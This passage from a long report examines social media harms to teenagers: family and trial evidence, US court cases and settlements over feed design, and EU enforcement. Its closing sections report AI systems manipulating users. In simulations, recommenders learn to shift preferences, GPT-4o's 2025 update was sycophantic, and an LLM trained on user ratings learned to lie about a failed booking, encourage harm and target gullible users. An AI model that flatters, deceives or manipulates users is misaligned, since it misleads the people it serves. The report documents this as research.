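|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes a day for each app | 32 of 75 | More deliberate use | Too short for a conversation, and a frequent cause of arguments |
| No access from 9pm to 7am | 53 of 81 | Better sleep | Many moved their use to earlier or later hours |
| Apps removed | 51 of 73 | Fewer distractions | Greatest loss of contact with friends |

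Families in all three groups reported better sleep and more time together, and many teenagers said they concentrated better. Teenagers were often irritable in the first week, which some parents compared to withdrawal. The social drawbacks came mainly from leaving Snapchat, where one parent said her child's friends planned "their whole weekend" in group chats. Teenagers who left missed the plans and the everyday talk around them. This fits the Dutch finding that Snapchat use tended to go with neutral or better scores.

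The curfew was the easiest to enforce, and families were most likely to continue it. That may be partly because many already took phones away at bedtime and so noticed little change.

The study can't establish how well any of the restrictions worked, as DSIT acknowledges. Families joined the group they felt most comfortable with, and some switched to another restriction when theirs proved too hard. A family that chooses to remove every app probably differs from one that chooses to change nothing, so comparing their results is weak evidence of the restriction's effect. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not monitor the phones. The month also included a school holiday with good weather. The interviews are more useful as evidence of practical problems, such as teenagers moving to an old phone or a laptop and parents giving in to requests for more time.

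On 15 June, a month before the report appeared, the prime minister announced a ban. DSIT's *Growing up online* (2026) sets out the plan to stop social media companies from serving anyone under 16. The teenagers' main complaint was that they had lost contact with friends who were still on Snapchat. That complaint might weaken under a ban, because many of those friends would have to leave too.

### When one teenager quits and when everyone does

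This difference between one teenager and a whole peer group is central to the dispute over harm. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, attributes much of the decline in American teenagers' mental health since about 2012 to smartphones and social media. He and his colleague Zachary Rausch concluded in the 2026 World Happiness Report that "social media is not safe for adolescents", as quoted in *UK tests social media limits with 300 teenagers* (2026).

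Critics, including the psychologist Candice Odgers, reply that the measured effects are too small to explain such a decline. Surveys find weak associations between time on social media and poor mental health. In randomised trials, people who quit for a few weeks feel only slightly better. The Danish teenagers who cut their use reported no change in well-being. The critics argue that stopping should help much more if social media were the main cause. Haidt and Rausch dispute that the effects are small.

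Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, sets that dispute aside and asks what the trials measure. He compares social media to smoking in a crowded, badly ventilated block of flats. If one resident quits, she still breathes her neighbours' smoke, so her health improves less than if everyone quit. Felton uses the comparison to explain the logic, not to imply that social media is as harmful as smoking.

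He distinguishes two effects on, say, a girl's depression score:

local effect = her score if only she quits − her score if nobody quits

global effect = her score if everyone quits − her score if nobody quits

Suppose her score is 10 while everyone is on social media, 9.5 if she alone quits and 7 if her whole school quits. The local effect is a fall of 0.5, and the global effect is a fall of 3. A trial that recruits scattered individuals compares only the 10 and the 9.5. Its result would be the same if her score after the whole school quit were 7, 9.5 or 11, so it can't show whether there is a large effect on the group.

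Felton describes several ways the second-hand effect could arise. Friends may show the girl posts on their own phones, or pass on anxiety they have picked up online. They may spend so much time on their apps that she has nobody to meet in person, in which case quitting by herself could make her lonelier. News organisations may publish gloomier stories because those spread well, and she will read them wherever she gets her news. Some second-hand effects could also be beneficial. For example, widespread use may lead the public to press companies to remove harmful posts, which would benefit everyone.

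Haidt's claim concerns children who join social media and use it for years, whereas most trials ask existing users, typically adults, to stop for one to three weeks. Someone who has compared herself with influencers since the age of 12 may not lose the habit in that time.

This argument is a convincing answer to critics who treat small effects in such trials as proof that social media has done little damage to a generation, but it isn't evidence that the damage occurred. Felton, who thanks Haidt and Rausch for commenting on his drafts, says he doesn't fully endorse their hypothesis, and he notes that economic hardship may also have harmed teenagers' mental health. If small effects in these trials can't count against the hypothesis, support for it has to come from other evidence. The existing trials are still useful to a parent deciding about one child, because that child's friends will probably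 stay online.

Researchers can measure the effect on a group by randomly assigning whole schools or communities, a design called a cluster-randomised trial. Felton cites one such trial, by Kuipers, Irvani and Mujani (2026), as suggestive evidence that larger interventions have larger effects per person. But only about a third of the other group members who were supposed to deactivate their accounts did so. The Born in Bradford research programme in England is preparing a trial that will restrict social media for entire school classes and measure mental health.

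Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect in December 2025. Because it applies nationwide, comparing trends there with those in similar countries could capture effects that a trial of individuals misses. Such comparisons are most credible over short periods, though, and Haidt's argument concerns years of use. Australians under 16 also still have older siblings and schoolmates on the apps. Any evaluation must also establish how many children left the apps, because a ban that most of them evade would produce little change even if social media were very harmful.

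### Are younger users more susceptible to design?

Lawmakers who set age limits usually assume that the same feature affects a 13-year-old more than an adult, and there are decent reasons to think so. Solarova and colleagues review research showing that the parts of the brain that respond to reward are especially active in adolescence, while those responsible for self-control keep maturing into the mid-twenties. Teenagers can usually tell that an advertisement is selling something, but they often miss that it is trying to change their attitudes. An ad label may not help much if they feel they know the influencer, because their trust in that person can outweigh the warning.

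Most of this evidence concerns advertising and general development, so it only weakly supports claims about autoplay or infinite scroll. Solarova and colleagues themselves call the resemblance between feeds and gambling theoretical. If self-control is still developing at 24, that also supports a gradual change with age better than a sharp cutoff at 16.

Little of the evidence described here compares age groups directly. DSIT cites research suggesting that adolescents go through periods of greater sensitivity to social media, but it concerns use as a whole, not particular features. In the Dutch study, age did not reliably predict who fared worse, but the participants were all between 14 and 18, and there were too few of them for a strong test. The American experiment on self-control included only adults, and the Danish experiment on delays included only teenagers. A platform could test whether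 age matters by switching off autoplay for randomly chosen users aged 14, 18 and 30 and comparing how much their viewing falls.

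## Is ranking protected speech or product design?

If a ranked feed is a company's speech, the First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can do about it. If it is a product, people it injures may be able to sue its maker, as they could over faulty brakes. US courts have not settled the question. On 5 August 2026 a federal judge in California found that personalised feeds are probably not speech. The next day a state judge in New Mexico refused to order changes to Meta's ranking, partly because he thought the First Amendment would forbid it.

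### What *Moody* and *Anderson* decided

Platforms in the US have two main legal defences. The First Amendment stops the government from dictating what a speaker says or which speech a publisher selects. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website may not "be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. So a platform generally can't be sued for libel over a user's post, although a newspaper can be sued over a reader's letter it prints.

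The Supreme Court applied the First Amendment to feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which a trade group challenged Texas and Florida laws restricting how large platforms moderate posts. The majority said that a platform makes expressive choices when it removes, labels or demotes posts under its own standards. It relied on older cases, including rulings that Florida could not force a newspaper to print politicians' replies to criticism and that Massachusetts could not force a parade to include a group whose message the organisers did not want to convey. The Court sent both laws back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either.

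The ruling also left open whether ranking based only on users' behaviour is protected speech. As Davila (2026) points out in *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, the majority said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett separately asked whether an algorithm that shows each user whatever it predicts they will like expresses anything. The status of most feeds is therefore partly unsettled, because they combine moderation rules with predictions of behaviour.

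Later in 2024, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" after TikTok's algorithm promoted a video of it to her. According to the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), the Third Circuit treated the algorithm as TikTok's own expressive activity. Section 230 protects platforms only from liability for other people's content, so it did not bar certain claims over the recommendation. The Third Circuit did not decide whether TikTok was to blame for the death.

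*Moody* and *Anderson* together suggest that a platform that calls its feed its own speech strengthens its First Amendment defence but may lose Section 230 protection. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* argues that a platform with less of one protection should have more of the other, but adds that the California ruling casts doubt on this. A platform could lose both if a court decided that its ranking was the company's own conduct and expressed nothing.

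### California's law on personalised feeds

California's SB 976, enacted in 2024, bars companies from showing an "addictive feed" to users they know are minors unless a parent consents. The law defines this as a feed that selects or orders posts using information about the user or their device. Minors can still use search and see posts from accounts they have asked to follow. Companies must let parents limit time on a personalised feed, with a default limit of one hour a day. From January 2027, companies must also follow state rules for checking whether a user is a minor.

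NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, challenged the law first. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, left the feed rules in place. JURIST's *US federal court upholds California social media youth protection law* (Nelson, 2025) reports that the court held NetChoice could not argue on its members' behalf that their feeds are expressive, because that varies "platform to platform". Google, Meta and TikTok then sued separately, each describing its own system.

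Judge Edward Davila refused to block the feed rules while those cases continue. The companies had argued that their feeds convey a message such as "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror" of the interests that users' behaviour suggests. He contrasted this with moderation, where people write rules that express a moral judgement, such as that hate speech is bad. A platform can show someone a series of cat videos without judging that cats are good. Davila also noted that recommendation systems may promote self-harm content that the same companies' rules condemn, which makes it hard to read the feed as a statement of their views.

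The mirror comparison fits the predictions better than the weights. Facebook's decision to stop counting the anger emoji, for example, looks like a judgement about which posts deserve an audience. The companies similarly argued that people choose a system's objectives. Davila answered that choosing to maximise engagement conveys no message, even if many people take part in the choice. That answer is persuasive for a rule such as "show her whatever she will watch longest", but less so for a weight that someone changed to reduce outrage.

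SB 976 may allow some judgements of the second kind. It exempts moderation and restricts ranking only when the ranking uses information about the user, so a platform could presumably still demote insults for everyone.

Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights*, calls the ruling a blow to platforms' First Amendment rights and to minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. Davila answers the second point by saying that minors can search for anything the feed would have shown them. But people can only search for what they already know to look for, and much of a feed's appeal is that it shows them things they wouldn't have known to search for.

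The ruling is preliminary, and Davila said further evidence could change the result. Later in August, he again refused to pause the law, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. In September, the companies asked the Ninth Circuit to block the law, as MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports. California filed its defence in early October, according to MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

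### Two verdicts in March 2026

People can sue platforms over the design of their feeds under ordinary negligence law. A plaintiff has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure was a substantial cause of the harm. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a combined $6 million, according to PPC Land (2026). The plaintiff, a young woman known in court as K.G.M., blamed how the apps worked rather than any particular post. She argued that features such as infinite scroll and autoplay had hooked her as a child and damaged her mental health.

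The award is tiny for companies of this size. At its second-quarter rate, Meta takes in $6 million from advertising about every 13 minutes. The legal theory matters more because thousands of individuals and school districts have brought similar suits, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). But one jury's verdict does not bind other juries, and paying damages does not require a company to remove the features.

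A day earlier, a jury in Santa Fe had imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta under New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. That verdict concerned what Meta had told people about its platforms. The jury had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state would not have used them if properly informed of the risks. It settled on 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. A claim about misleading statements largely avoids the dispute over whether ranking is protected speech, since a company has no First Amendment right to deceive its customers.

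### What the New Mexico judge refused to change

Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares. Meta compared the case to one against a polluting factory, in which a court may stop the pollution but not close the factory. Biedscheid adopted the comparison and ruled against Meta. He treated the platforms as the factory, the posts and advertisements as its output, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

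His order of 6 August requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. He limited spending to five years, rather than the 15 proposed by the state's expert, because a longer programme would pay for harms that do not yet exist. He also accepted the state's evidence that Meta's platforms are a substantial cause of a youth mental health crisis, although the research leaves that causal claim more open.

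*New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the state also wanted Meta to remove infinite scroll and autoplay. Biedscheid agreed that these features, along with recommendations, like counts and notifications, encourage addictive or problematic use. But he did not order Meta to change infinite scroll, autoplay or the ranking algorithm.

His legal reason was that these features determine how people see posts, so an order to change them might violate the First Amendment and Section 230. He also worried that an order against Meta alone would be unfair, because its rivals use the same features and were not in court. Such an order could damage Meta's business and send teenagers to other apps. He called the state's proposals for the algorithm "vague and aspirational" and left rules on industry-wide features to legislatures and government agencies.

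He did restrict the features he considered least connected to content. For users under 18 in New Mexico, Meta must:

- stop most push notifications from 10pm to 7am and during school hours;
- hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them;
- limit use of Facebook and Instagram to 90 hours a month in total.

The monthly limit averages about three hours a day, but a teenager could use it up in nine ten-hour days. Parents can override the rule on like counts, but not this limit.

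The order rejects Section 230 as a defence to liability because the case is about design, but then cites Section 230 as a reason not to change the design. One way to reconcile the two is that a company ordered to pay for harm can still decide how to present posts, but loses that choice if a court rewrites the ranking. The difference is smaller in practice, since a company that keeps paying for the harm a feature causes has a strong reason to drop it.

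Even the rule on like counts is open to dispute. The Ninth Circuit struck down California's similar rule in 2025 because the rule regulated speech based on its content, JURIST reported. That decision does not bind New Mexico's courts, but it contradicts Biedscheid's view that like counts are safe to regulate.

He was less hesitant about Meta's AI chatbots. The order requires Meta to prevent them from having romantic or sexualised conversations with minors, and its section on chatbots does not discuss the First Amendment. Meta says it will appeal the ruling, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The five years of restrictions would not run during an appeal if Meta posted a bond.

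### What Meta agreed to

Meta accepted broader restrictions in a settlement with most US states. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, entered the settlement as a consent judgment on 26 August 2026, which means a court can enforce it like any other order. The parties to a consent judgment can agree to terms that a judge might hesitate to impose, without settling whether the First Amendment would have allowed those terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Individuals and school districts can still sue, as JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* explains.

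In the table, a default applies unless someone changes it, a choice applies only if someone selects it, and a hard limit applies whatever the user wants. Some terms are defaults for parents but hard limits for teenagers.

| Term for users under 18 | Type | Who can lift or change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram | Default for parents, hard limit for teenagers | A supervising parent |
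| No access from midnight to 6am, except to messages and settings | Default for parents, hard limit for teenagers | A supervising parent |
| Notifications muted during school hours, except for messages and security alerts | Default | A supervising parent can adjust the hours |
| Like and reaction counts hidden | Default for parents, hard limit for teenagers | A supervising parent |
| Chronological feed in place of the personalised one | Choice | The teenager, unless a parent has locked it on |
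| Autoplay off | Choice | The teenager, unless a parent requires it |
| No filters that imitate cosmetic surgery | Hard limit | Neither the teenager nor a parent |

*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) stresses that only a parent can lift the time limit and the night block, so a teenager whose parents never set up supervision is stuck with both. These defaults rely on inertia, as autoplay does, but to reduce use rather than increase it.

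The two-hour limit doesn't count time spent on messages or on videos of at least 22 minutes, according to PPC Land. A teenager who has used up the allowance on short videos can still watch a 25-minute one, although Meta may not suggest it. Opening a second account shouldn't get around the limit, because Meta has to look for accounts that belong to the same person and apply one limit to all of them. Meta must also interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use and show a notice after 15 minutes without a break. TikTok tested a similar reminder, and it had little effect.

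EPIC, a privacy group, objects that the settlement leaves the main cause of harm in place, because Meta can still use behavioural data to keep teenagers in the app. The personalised feed remains the default, but Meta must offer new teenage users the chronological feed within ten days and again every 90 days, without preselecting an answer. These prompts should lead more teenagers to switch than a setting buried in a menu would, but probably still a minority, because people rarely change defaults. California's SB 976 reverses the default, so a user known to be a minor gets a personalised feed only if a parent agrees.

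Nobody can judge the results yet. The interruptions and the chronological option are due by late December 2026, and the time limit and night block by late February 2027. An independent auditor paid by Meta will have access to internal data and staff, review compliance for five years, and publish summaries. The courts that enter the agreement can enforce or modify it.

### Payments that depend on rivals

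PPC Land interprets the settlement documents as requiring Meta to pay at least $12.2 billion over ten years and at most $17.2 billion. Meta (2026) puts the total at about $18 billion and counts Texas among the participants, but JURIST describes Texas's deal, worth more than $1 billion, as separate.

The states receive roughly the last $5 billion only if Meta's competitors accept similar time limits and age checks, and the more profitable ones also agree to comparable payments. Meta's announcement mentions only TikTok and YouTube, but the agreement also names Snap. If all three adopt the restrictions, Meta's own become stricter, with a daily limit of one hour per app and a night block from 10pm to 7am.

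This partly addresses Biedscheid's concern about restricting one company but not its rivals. Meta says teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, and a common standard would make that harder. It would also spare Meta a competitive disadvantage, which may be worth more to it than the extra payment. But state officials now have a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals, whatever the merits of each case.

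### Europe's question about risk

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. To enforce it, the European Commission does not have to decide whether a feed is speech or a product, or prove that an app injured a particular child. The Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (6 February 2026).

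The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not properly assess how these features could harm users and ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It found TikTok's screen-time tools "easy to dismiss", which is consistent with the company's own test of its prompt. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender system. These changes would affect the features that Biedscheid left unchanged, and would apply to adults as well as minors.

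TikTok rejected the findings, which do not determine the outcome of the investigation. The Commission reached similar preliminary findings about Facebook and Instagram on 10 July. In a final decision, it can fine a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide turnover.

Treating design as a risk avoids much of the American dispute, but the Commission still has to define a safe design. "Adapt the recommender system" is no more precise than the proposals Biedscheid rejected as vague. A company could respond with many different changes, and the Commission would need a measure, such as night-time use by minors, to tell whether they had worked.

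### Are design claims really about content?

Platforms argue that lawsuits over design are really lawsuits over content. They say people keep scrolling because the posts interest them, and when scrolling harms people, the posts are often the reason. On this view, a jury that punishes a platform for infinite scroll is punishing it for what its users posted, which Section 230 forbids. They also argue that the First Amendment protects an engaging feed just as it protects a novel that keeps readers up at night, which no court would order the author to make less gripping.

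Plaintiffs respond that courts should look at what the company would have to do to avoid liability. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit claiming that Snapchat's speed filter, combined with its system of rewards, encouraged dangerous behaviour. Snap could have removed the filter without changing anyone's posts. Nevada's highest court similarly found in 2025 that the claims against TikTok rested on a duty to provide a reasonably safe app and not on a failure to remove posts. In April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts also ruled that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta.

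This answer is convincing for notifications, because Meta can stop sending them at 3am without reading or removing any posts. It also works fairly well for infinite scroll, since a feed that pauses every 20 posts can contain the same posts in the same order. Interesting posts are part of why the feature keeps people scrolling, but the company can fix the feature without changing the posts.

Ranking is harder to classify as speech or design. To stop recommending videos about suicide to a distressed teenager, TikTok has to judge the content of its videos. SB 976 is easier to defend as a design rule because a ban on using minors' viewing histories requires no such judgement. But that kind of rule doesn't match the complaint in some injury cases. Parents whose child died copying a video object to that video and the decision to recommend it, not to the use of her viewing history.

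The objection is therefore strongest in cases like *Anderson*. The Third Circuit held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendation because it was TikTok's own expression, which lets TikTok argue that the First Amendment protects it. Companies may have to go to trial before appeals courts resolve such conflicts. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit declined to hear Meta's early appeal in the states' case, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*. The court's reason was that Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not give immunity from being sued.

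## Does training on user feedback teach AI systems to influence users?

A system that learns from people's reactions can get better results by giving them what they already like or by changing what they like. In simulations, software that plans ahead learns to change people's tastes. Nobody has publicly shown that a working feed algorithm has learned to do this. With chatbots and agents built on large language models, the clearest problem so far has been flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on users' ratings, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering.

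### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that changing people gets more clicks than showing them things that interest them. In an interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he described the strategy as sending a person a chain of posts that turns them into "somebody else who is more susceptible to clicking" on what comes later.

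Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) explains how a recommendation system rewarded for clicks could benefit from changing its users' views. The easier a person is to predict, the fewer items the system shows them that they don't click, and Russell thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict than moderates. The system could therefore get more clicks by making a moderate more extreme, even if nobody at the company wanted that.

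Russell also said in the interview that algorithms "have learned to manipulate people", but added that this was according to mathematical models. He said the data that could settle the question is hidden inside the companies.

There is good reason to doubt that this happens much, because changing a user's tastes is slow and uncertain, while showing her something she already likes is rewarded immediately. The small gains from changing her tastes could also be hard to detect amid the day-to-day variation in her behaviour. Whether a system would pursue those gains anyway depends on how far ahead it optimises.

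### Predicting the next click and planning ahead

A system is called myopic if it chooses each post for the reaction it expects to that post. X's scoring formula works this way. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward over time:

total = reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the reward after that + …

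The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If it is 0, the system is myopic.

As an invented example, suppose a woman watches 50% of the cooking videos an app shows her and 30% of the angry political ones. Being shown one political video changes her taste, so that she then has an 80% chance of watching the next one.

| Plan | Chance she watches the first video | Chance she watches the second | Expected views |
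|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking, then cooking | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Politics, then politics | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A myopic system starts with cooking, because 0.5 is more than 0.3, and never observes the result of starting with politics. A system that counts both views equally starts with politics, because the change in her taste more than makes up for the worse first result. If later views count for less, politics is still the better plan as long as their weight, γ, is above two-thirds.

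Planning over more videos makes smaller changes worthwhile. The political plan does better over two videos only if her chance of watching the second rises above 70%, but over ten videos it does better if her chance of watching each of the last nine rises above about 52%.

Only a system that plans ahead gets credit for changing a user, which gives it a direct incentive to do so. A myopic system can still change people as a side effect. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) provides a mathematical method for studying this in systems that treat users' tastes as fixed even though recommendations change them. A company could also select for long-term influence without any planning software. If it tests two myopic versions for months and keeps the one that people use more, it may be choosing the one that changes them more.

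The data would look the same if the woman had always enjoyed political arguments but had never come across these videos. Clicks alone are therefore not enough to tell whether the system created her taste or matched one she already had.

### Simulations of systems that change their users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) turns Russell's argument into a model. The model represents a user's tastes and each item as lists of numbers. It calculates engagement by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, so engagement is high when an item fits the user's tastes. After each choice, simulated users drift towards tastes that would be easier to satisfy with the items they expect to see next. Users with certain tastes also choose more consistently, which lets a recommender get more engagement from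 them.

The table shows the total engagement each recommender achieved, and what the same items would have been worth to users with different tastes.

| Recommender | Judged by users' tastes at the time | Judged by their original tastes | Judged by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
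| Planning ahead, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that planned ahead produced 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations would have been worthless to users with their original tastes. The myopic system pushed tastes in the same direction, but less.

The penalised version changed users' tastes much less. Its engagement was about 30% lower than the unpenalised planner's, which is a large loss for a company that sells advertising, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. Compared with the myopic system, the loss was only about 8%.

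The last column is there because keeping people's tastes fixed would be a poor goal. As Russell said in the World Economic Forum interview, reading a newspaper changes what people want, and we generally approve of that. Carroll and colleagues use random recommendations as a rough stand-in for how tastes would develop if nobody steered them. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) asks whether a machine should serve a person as they are in 2022 or as they will be in 2035. Neither he nor the model provides an answer. The penalty discourages unfamiliar changes, including some that people might welcome.

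Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, study the causal chain behind the same incentive. A recommendation can affect a user's opinions, which affect later clicks, which determine the reward. The software can increase its reward this way without observing or representing the opinions. They say an algorithm exploits "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations could not change anyone's preferences.

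In the simulation, a recommender chooses 30 political articles in sequence, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side makes the user more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%.

The algorithm learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session mostly testing how a left-wing user responded to left-wing and centrist articles. It then showed mainly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked on but which made the user more partisan. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user now clicked on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on the centrist user, because no articles it showed made that user more partisan.

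A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever source had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm kept settling on tampering even though a safer policy did nearly as well. But the result also suggests that a company might be able to avoid tampering without losing many clicks.

Both simulations assume that recommendations can change users in ways that increase the system's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect on studies of social media users but simplified it greatly, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a system that plans ahead would act on the incentive to change users. The results are good evidence that learning software can find such a strategy where one exists, but they don't show whether one exists in real feeds.

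### Evidence from working recommenders

Platforms have used systems that optimize for longer-term results. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a three-week test on YouTube, where the existing system ranked videos by expected immediate engagement. For a small share of users, researchers ranked videos by expected engagement over a longer period instead, and those users had longer sessions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes another YouTube system, which learned to pick from about a million videos. It supplied only part of the recommendations, and the company judged it by viewing time. *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports gains from a similar approach on a recommender with a billion users.

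These tests show that planning ahead can increase engagement in practice, but not how. The planning system may have lengthened YouTube sessions by changing viewers' tastes, or by choosing videos that led naturally to others they would enjoy. The test compared a myopic system with a planning one, so if YouTube had also surveyed both groups about their interests before and after, it could have checked whether the planning system changed those interests more.

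A field experiment in China shows how a feed can learn from an attempt to influence its users. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week in 2022 when one of the country's largest short-video apps tried to get people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly reminders that it was late. For a randomly chosen group of users, the app ranked these videos higher between 1am and 5am until one appeared in the user's feed. About 18% of the group received a reminder, compared with 2% of other users.

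In the group that was meant to sleep more, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the feed doesn't rank, did not change.

Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed an existing taste that the feed had underserved. People watched the celebrities, the system treated this as a sign of interest, and it kept recommending related entertainment after the campaign. In their view, the feed changed because the system had more information about users' tastes, which stayed the same.

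The lasting shift in recommendations supports this, but some details fit less well. In the following weeks, the share of celebrity videos in people's feeds rose only 0.6% from its usual level, while the share of games videos rose 3.9%. People who stay up later may also watch different things, which would change the feed even if it had learned nothing from the reminders. The experiment did not measure tastes directly, so it cannot rule out that some changed.

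*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study in which Spotify users who received nudges towards unfamiliar music explored more at first. The effect faded but left some lasting change in their listening profiles. The 2023 experiment on X found that switching on a ranked feed changed some political opinions. Neither result shows that an algorithm had learned to cause such changes because training rewarded them.

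### How ratings can reward flattery

Developers of AI assistants also train on people's reactions. They start with a model that has learned to continue text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some of the scores come from people, often paid raters who compare two answers to the same prompt. Since people cannot rate every answer, developers typically train a second model to predict their ratings, much as Meta predicts survey answers for Facebook posts.

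Training on user feedback can produce sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Suppose people show an assistant their business plans, and 55% give a thumbs-up to an answer that points out a serious flaw, while 70% give a thumbs-up to one that praises the plan. Training on those ratings favours praise. This can happen even if users don't want flattery, because many of them may not know about the flaw.

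Developers combine ratings with other scores, so the result depends on the weights, as it does in a feed. If the critical answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.55 for approval, and the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.7, the critical answer has the higher total when both count equally, 1.45 to 1.30. When approval counts three times as much as accuracy, the flattering answer has the higher total, 2.70 to 2.55.

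### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

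Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and adjusted how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably contributed, but OpenAI did not report an experiment that isolated their effect.

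The new model did well in automated tests before release, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but they had not been asked to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

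A trial that measures user approval is a poor check on a model trained to win approval, because flattery improves both the training score and the trial result. Facebook had a similar problem when it judged changes to its feed by the "meaningful social interactions" the feed was built to increase. OpenAI's account is good evidence about what ChatGPT told people, but it doesn't measure whether anyone acted on the advice or came to harm.

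### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a developer relies much more heavily on such ratings. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

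The trained model learned to give harmful answers in all four settings tested. When users said they wanted to take drugs or commit a theft, it encouraged them. When a flight booking failed, it told users the booking had gone through, since they couldn't see the error. It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

The fourth setting most resembles the two-video example. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying a cigarette, and those who did it had a pleasant experience and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

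In another test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. It could still do this when the descriptions did not mention that the users were gullible. A company that looked only at average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem, yet 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would have been 10 million people.

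The attempted fixes had mixed results:

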